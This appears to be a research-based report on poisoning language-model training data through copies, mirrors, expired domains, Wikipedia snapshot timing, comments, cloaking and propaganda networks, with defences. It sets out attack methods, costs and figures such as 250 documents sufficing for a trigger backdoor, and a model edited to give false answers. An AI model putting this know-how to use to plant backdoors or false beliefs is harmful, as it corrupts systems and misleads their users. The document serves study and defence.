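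Blocking therefore seems to raise the share of copies in training corpora. Suppose 200 of 1,000 articles each have one copy on another site, and deduplication finds every pair and keeps one member at random. The corpus then has 1,000 documents, of which 100, or 10%, are copies. Now suppose the publishers of 300 articles block the crawler, and 60 of those articles have copies. The crawler gets 700 originals and all 200 copies. Deduplication leaves 760 documents, of which 130, or 17%, are copies.

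Altered copies rise in number as well as share, because 60 of them no longer have an original that could be chosen instead, so no rule for choosing the better version can keep them out.

Other factors counteract this effect. A publisher that blocks crawlers may also block the scraper sites that would have copied its articles. Some AI companies pay publishers for direct access, which brings originals back into their corpora, and older crawls still contain pages from before the block. The effect is therefore probably largest in new open corpora, whose builders rarely have such agreements.

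The audit and Wired's count measure how many websites refuse crawlers, not where the documents in a corpus came from, so they do not settle the matter. A direct test would take publishers that started blocking crawlers on a known date and compare crawls from before and after that date. For each publisher, researchers would count how many of its articles appear in each crawl at the original address and how many appear only at other addresses.

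Blocking archives can also make altered copies harder to detect. Lozo notes that archived versions help hold outlets accountable when they revise stories. If the Internet Archive has no copy of the flood report and the newspaper refuses crawlers, a corpus builder who finds the version without "not" on a mirror may have nothing to compare it with.

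## What could an attacker do through redistributors that is harder at the source?

Someone who wanted a model to learn that the dam failed could try to delete the "not" from the flood report on the newspaper's website, but they would need an editor's password or have to break into the site, and the reporter would probably notice within hours. Putting a copy without the "not" on another website takes little more than a domain name.

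Suppose an attacker cannot edit the original but can publish, buy or break into a copy, and wants a model to train on that copy.

| | Changing the original | Changing a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A break-in or a corrupt employee | Often only a domain name and hosting |
| Access | The publisher controls it | Anyone can publish a copy |
| Chance of discovery | High, because the author and regular readers know the text | Low, because few readers compare a copy with the original |
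| Correction | The publisher fixes one page | Every site's owner has to fix its own copy, and the attacker may own some of the sites |
| Reach | Everyone who copies the page later also copies the change | Only crawlers and readers that use this copy |

The original is a better target than a copy only in its reach. An altered copy competes with the original and every faithful copy, so the attacker usually needs either many altered copies or a subject on which little else has been written.

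### Buying the address of a copy

Anyone who buys an expired domain can serve any file at its old addresses. When an attacker does this to a dataset of image addresses, Carlini and colleagues call it split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and a later downloader see different files at the same address.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. Older datasets contain more expired domains, but on the day COYO-700M, another image dataset, was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

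To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of an image and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect on a model without changing anything online. For each of ten pictures, they chose a false label and replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on the result gave six of the ten pictures their false labels. In a similar test, a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as explicit.

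These results concern images. In a text crawl, someone who buys an expired domain can't change the pages already stored, only what the next crawl finds. An abandoned mirror would be useful to buy because other sites still link to it, so link-based ranking would still favour it. There are no known cases of anyone doing this to poison a text corpus, but criminals already do something similar. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have taken over the expired domains of defunct banks and script libraries to steal data or spread malware.

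The researchers looked for real attacks and found none, but that was more than three years ago. Six of the datasets have since gained hash lists, but three large ones released after the paper's first version still had no hashes when the researchers revised it.

### Catching an edit in a snapshot

Wikipedia is an exception to the comparison above, because anyone can edit the original. It relies on volunteers to correct false edits quickly, but corpus builders normally use its official snapshots instead of crawling the live site. If a snapshot captures a false edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it on the site minutes later.

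Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for making a malicious edit just before a snapshot copies the article, so that the snapshot keeps the edit even if it is later reverted. English Wikipedia's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

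They combined the two measurements to estimate that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles, or more than 400,000. They did not test this by making edits. The estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and the bans that a mass attack would bring, so the real figure would be much lower. It also assumes only one attempt per article, though an attacker targeting a single article could try again. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one.

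Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Visiting the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a randomly chosen malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in that time. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that is reverted from 50% to 90%. They told Wikipedia about the problem, but do not report that it adopted either.

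Both defences work only if someone notices the edit. A false edit that nobody spots for a year will be in every snapshot taken during that year, however Wikipedia times them. Frontrunning therefore matters most for crude edits, which filters and readers are also more likely to catch.

### A mirror that kept what its source had removed

In a 2025 case, a real attacker exploited the same gap between a source and its copy. Programmers who use the language Go usually download packages through a mirror that Google runs. The mirror stores each version of a package when someone first requests it, so that the version stays available and never changes.

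In February 2025, the security company Socket reported that someone had published a package in 2021 under a name very close to that of BoltDB, a popular database. The package contained a backdoor that let the attacker control a victim's computer. After the mirror stored this version, the attacker changed the public repository so that the same version number pointed to harmless code. Anyone who inspected the repository saw nothing wrong, but the mirror kept distributing the backdoor for more than three years.

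The mirror's copy matched what the attacker had released, so the mirror had not altered it. The copy was dangerous because it was still the old version after the source had changed.

Go also keeps a public log of package hashes, which guarantees that everyone gets the same bytes for a given version. In this case the log worked as intended, so everyone who downloaded that version got the backdoor. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar public logs for datasets, to stop a maintainer from giving different users different data, but those logs would not stop everyone from getting the same malicious data.

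Socket's case was an attack on programmers. A model could learn from such code if a corpus builder collected it from a mirror, but that is only an inference, and a single package would probably have little effect.

### Which other routes work?

In the table, "observed" means someone has used the route outside a test, "demonstrated" means researchers made it work in a test, and "inferred" means it looks feasible but has no known example.

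| Route | Status |
|---|---|
| Expired domains in image datasets | Demonstrated |
| Edits timed before a Wikipedia snapshot | Inferred from measurements |
| Abandoned text mirrors | Inferred |
| Software mirrors | Observed against programmers, inferred for training |
| Display advertisements on web pages | Tested, and did not work |
| Advertisements inserted into podcasts | Inferred |
| Paid press releases | Observed, though for publicity |
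| Comments on web pages | Demonstrated in a simulation |
| Pages shown only to crawlers | Observed for search spam, inferred for training |
| Re-uploaded datasets | Inferred, but demonstrated for a model |

Buying an advertisement is a legal way to add text to someone else's page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders that only a browser would fill, and none contained text from an advertiser.

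The researchers also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Most advertising slots then filled, but the advertisements were usually in separate frames that text extraction does not read. The little text outside those frames came from the advertising networks' own software. The study did not cover sponsored articles, or advertisements that a server inserts before sending the page. Podcast advertisements work much like these server-inserted ones, so an attacker who bought a podcast slot could still get their words into transcripts.

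Paid distribution can get a press release into a model. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies influence operations, gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the start of a press release by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The model completed it almost word for word. A group of public relations websites had circulated the release. The sites probably copied it faithfully, so the case does not show that anyone altered the text.

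Comments let people add text to pages they don't own. The computational propaganda study replaced comments in stored pages with its own text, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering used for Olmo 3. About 72% of the comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering, so about 4% survived both. Only 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments, so the inserted text survived on 0.13% of all pages.

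The researchers calculate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in a corpus would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages, including pages without comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 at the measured survival rate, although spam filters and moderators would raise that number.

A compromised server can also use cloaking, which means sending one page to crawlers and another to people. Criminals have done this for years to advertise pharmacies and counterfeit goods in search results. The site's owner sees the normal page, while the search engine stores one full of spam. The same method could put false text into a training corpus. Kirchner and colleagues found that a page's owner could use it to deceive web archives. However, the false page would stay in Common Crawl's public files, where anyone could compare it with the page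 that people see.

The closest demonstration of an attack through a re-uploaded dataset used a language model rather than a dataset. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the original developer's name with one letter missing. Someone could do the same with a text dataset, but a downloader who compared its hashes with the original's would detect the change.

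### How much poisoned text is enough?

The best evidence suggests that whether a poisoning attack works depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus. Training corpora keep growing, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share, but this may not protect large models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

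The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. In a smaller experiment, the success of a trigger that made a model switch from English to German also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

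The largest training set Souly and colleagues tested had 260 billion tokens. The corpus for JoyAI-LLM Flash is about 80 times larger, so assuming that the same number of poisoned documents would work on current models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one because that number barely changed across the sizes tested. A bigger gap is that they did not test whether the behaviour persists through realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger.

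A theoretical follow-up, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), examines how the damage from poisoning changes with scale. Its language-model experiments added gibberish or French translations to the training data, and its scaling curves measure how well the models then predict clean text. Like the 250-document experiment, these experiments do not test whether a model learns false claims.

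### Does this apply to false facts?

Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a trigger is easy, because no other document contradicts that behaviour. Every accurate report about a famous dam, however, would contradict a claim that the dam had failed. The experiment by Souly and colleagues shows that a few hundred documents can affect a model trained on billions of others, but not that 250 copies of the flood report without "not" would change the model's answer. The attack would be more plausible if the flood were obscure and only three accurate reports existed, because far fewer documents would contradict the false copies.

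The computational propaganda study came closer to testing beliefs. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, plus short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. They then checked which rival the models assigned a higher probability of appearing in favourable sentences.

The largest model trained on clean text chose the option the attacker favoured 52.5% of the time, close to chance. When 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, the rate rose to 63.7%. The poisoned tokens numbered about 520,000, not much more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. But the passages in this study were short, so an attacker would need roughly 10,000 of them.

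The amount of poisoned text again seems to matter more than its share of the training set. Multiplying the shares reported in the study by the size of each training set gives the amounts. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 percentage points, and about 280,000 moved a model 11 times larger, trained on 11 times as much text, by 11.1 points.

Later training on ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the effect. In the largest model, the shift from the heaviest dose fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. For passages without question-and-answer labels, which would look most natural on a web page, it fell to about zero. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

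These models were tiny by current standards, and a preference between car makers differs from a belief about a documented event. Still, the experiment suggests that an attacker can shift a newly trained model with fairly little effort, but that most of the shift may disappear before anyone uses the model.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution was named.

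Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so much of this text probably entered the corpus through redistributors. A blocklist of official sites would have missed most of it. The figures count copied passages and do not measure how many were altered.

The researchers then continued training the model Llama 2 13B on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers were more favourable to China's government than the unmodified model's. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The model's earlier training had included little Chinese text, and the articles were concentrated near the end of training, so the experiment probably overstates the effect they would have if scattered through a large corpus.

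### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models through redistribution. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it consists of about 150 websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network is an aggregator whose sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own articles.

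In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to target chatbots more than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The next month, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers and debunked them in 48%, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

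*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions and had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. It also argued that NewsGuard had counted some answers against the chatbots even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times in two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

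They attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Nearly all came in answers to narrow questions about claims that appeared in Pravda articles and almost nowhere else. If grooming had worked, they argue, the citations would have appeared in answers to many kinds of question.

Later audits have clarified the dispute without ending it. The Global Disinformation Index's audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), used only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger audit of nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models, using questions that software generated from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

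| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard | 5% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, for two models |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions about Ukraine and Kremlin narratives | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |

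The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI's figures also include answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. A leading chatbot is unlikely to give Kremlin propaganda in response to an ordinary question about the war, but may well do so when asked whether Russia has captured a particular village.

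Data voids and grooming can both apply as explanations. A network can deliberately fill data voids by publishing thousands of articles on neglected subjects, or create them by inventing events. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure to laundered claims and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

For training corpora, it matters more whether the claims came from training or from a live web search. The audits mostly point to search, because the chatbots often cited pages they had just found. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the ranking within 24 hours. That is far too fast for training, so despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

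DFRLab looked for the Pravda network directly in training data. By November 2025, Common Crawl had stored about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if a single release of the usual size contained all of them, they would make up about one page in 54,000.

DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence. A page in Common Crawl may never pass a developer's filters, as DFRLab's own tests show. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian propaganda site during 2023, but Llama 3.1 405B could not reproduce that site's articles. The model did reproduce a false RT article about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had stored at least 17 times. Llama's training data end in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the tests can't show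 whether newer models have learned from Pravda.

There is evidence that people have attempted this, but not that they have succeeded. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned websites resembling Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages for Germany. At least three such sites about Armenia went online before their hosting provider blocked them.

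### Poison Fountain

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to feed faulty text to AI crawlers. Owners who join redistribute the project's text, and they can do so without showing it to human visitors.

AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026) describes code that looks correct but contains subtle errors. It presents the poisoning movement as retaliation against crawlers that ignore robots.txt and overload small sites. In a forum thread, *Poison Fountain*, one commenter suggested that the project could push AI companies to pay for data, while another read its website as a plain attempt to resist AI as a threat.

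If the faulty code started as someone's working program, it is an altered copy made with intent to harm. If the project wrote the code from scratch, participating sites are distributing unaltered copies of code that was faulty from the start.

Poison Fountain aims to supply crawlers with a terabyte a day by the end of 2026, or roughly 250 billion tokens. At that rate, it would match the whole JoyAI-LLM Flash corpus in 12 weeks. But the target doesn't measure how much would reach training. If a site gives every crawler the same file, exact hashing reduces the copies to one. Corpus builders can also try to run code, although plenty of legitimate code on the web doesn't run either. There is no public evidence so far that Poison Fountain has changed any model.

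### What limits an attacker?

Filtering removes most poisoned text, but mostly without detecting the attack. In the computational propaganda study, natural comments survived the filters 7.2% of the time and the attacker's comments 5.5%, so the filters were mostly removing low-quality pages. This also limits how much an attacker can gain from better writing. When GPT-4.1 revised the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, survival did not improve significantly.

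Deduplication made no difference in that study because each comment was on a different page. Whole articles copied across many sites are easier to remove, but an attacker might benefit if the retention rule keeps the altered version, or if the weighting scheme repeats texts that have many copies.

Technical mistakes keep some campaigns' text out of crawled data. DFRLab found that Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media, used scripts to load its articles. Common Crawl does not run those scripts, so although it had stored many of the pages, those that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

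A corpus builder who rewrites web pages removes strange text much better than false text. The computational propaganda researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, and a trigger phrase in 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but not against false claims written in fluent prose.

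Blocking known sites helps, but it mostly misses copies of the text at other addresses. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*, NewsGuard argues that such lists can't keep up because the network keeps adding domains and its claims also circulate elsewhere.

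Evidence from web searches supports that argument. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. The best language model tested did better by reading the text, but its F1 score was only 0.73. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost vanished from the results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims did not clearly change. That test had only 34 pairs of answers, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

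The computational propaganda study recommends separating comments from the main text and treating pages with open comment forms more cautiously. It also suggests comparing versions of a page from different crawls and flagging text that appears only in later ones. This could expose a mirror whose new owner has changed old articles, since Common Crawl would still have the earlier pages. It would not work on a site that published the false version from the start, because every stored version would match.
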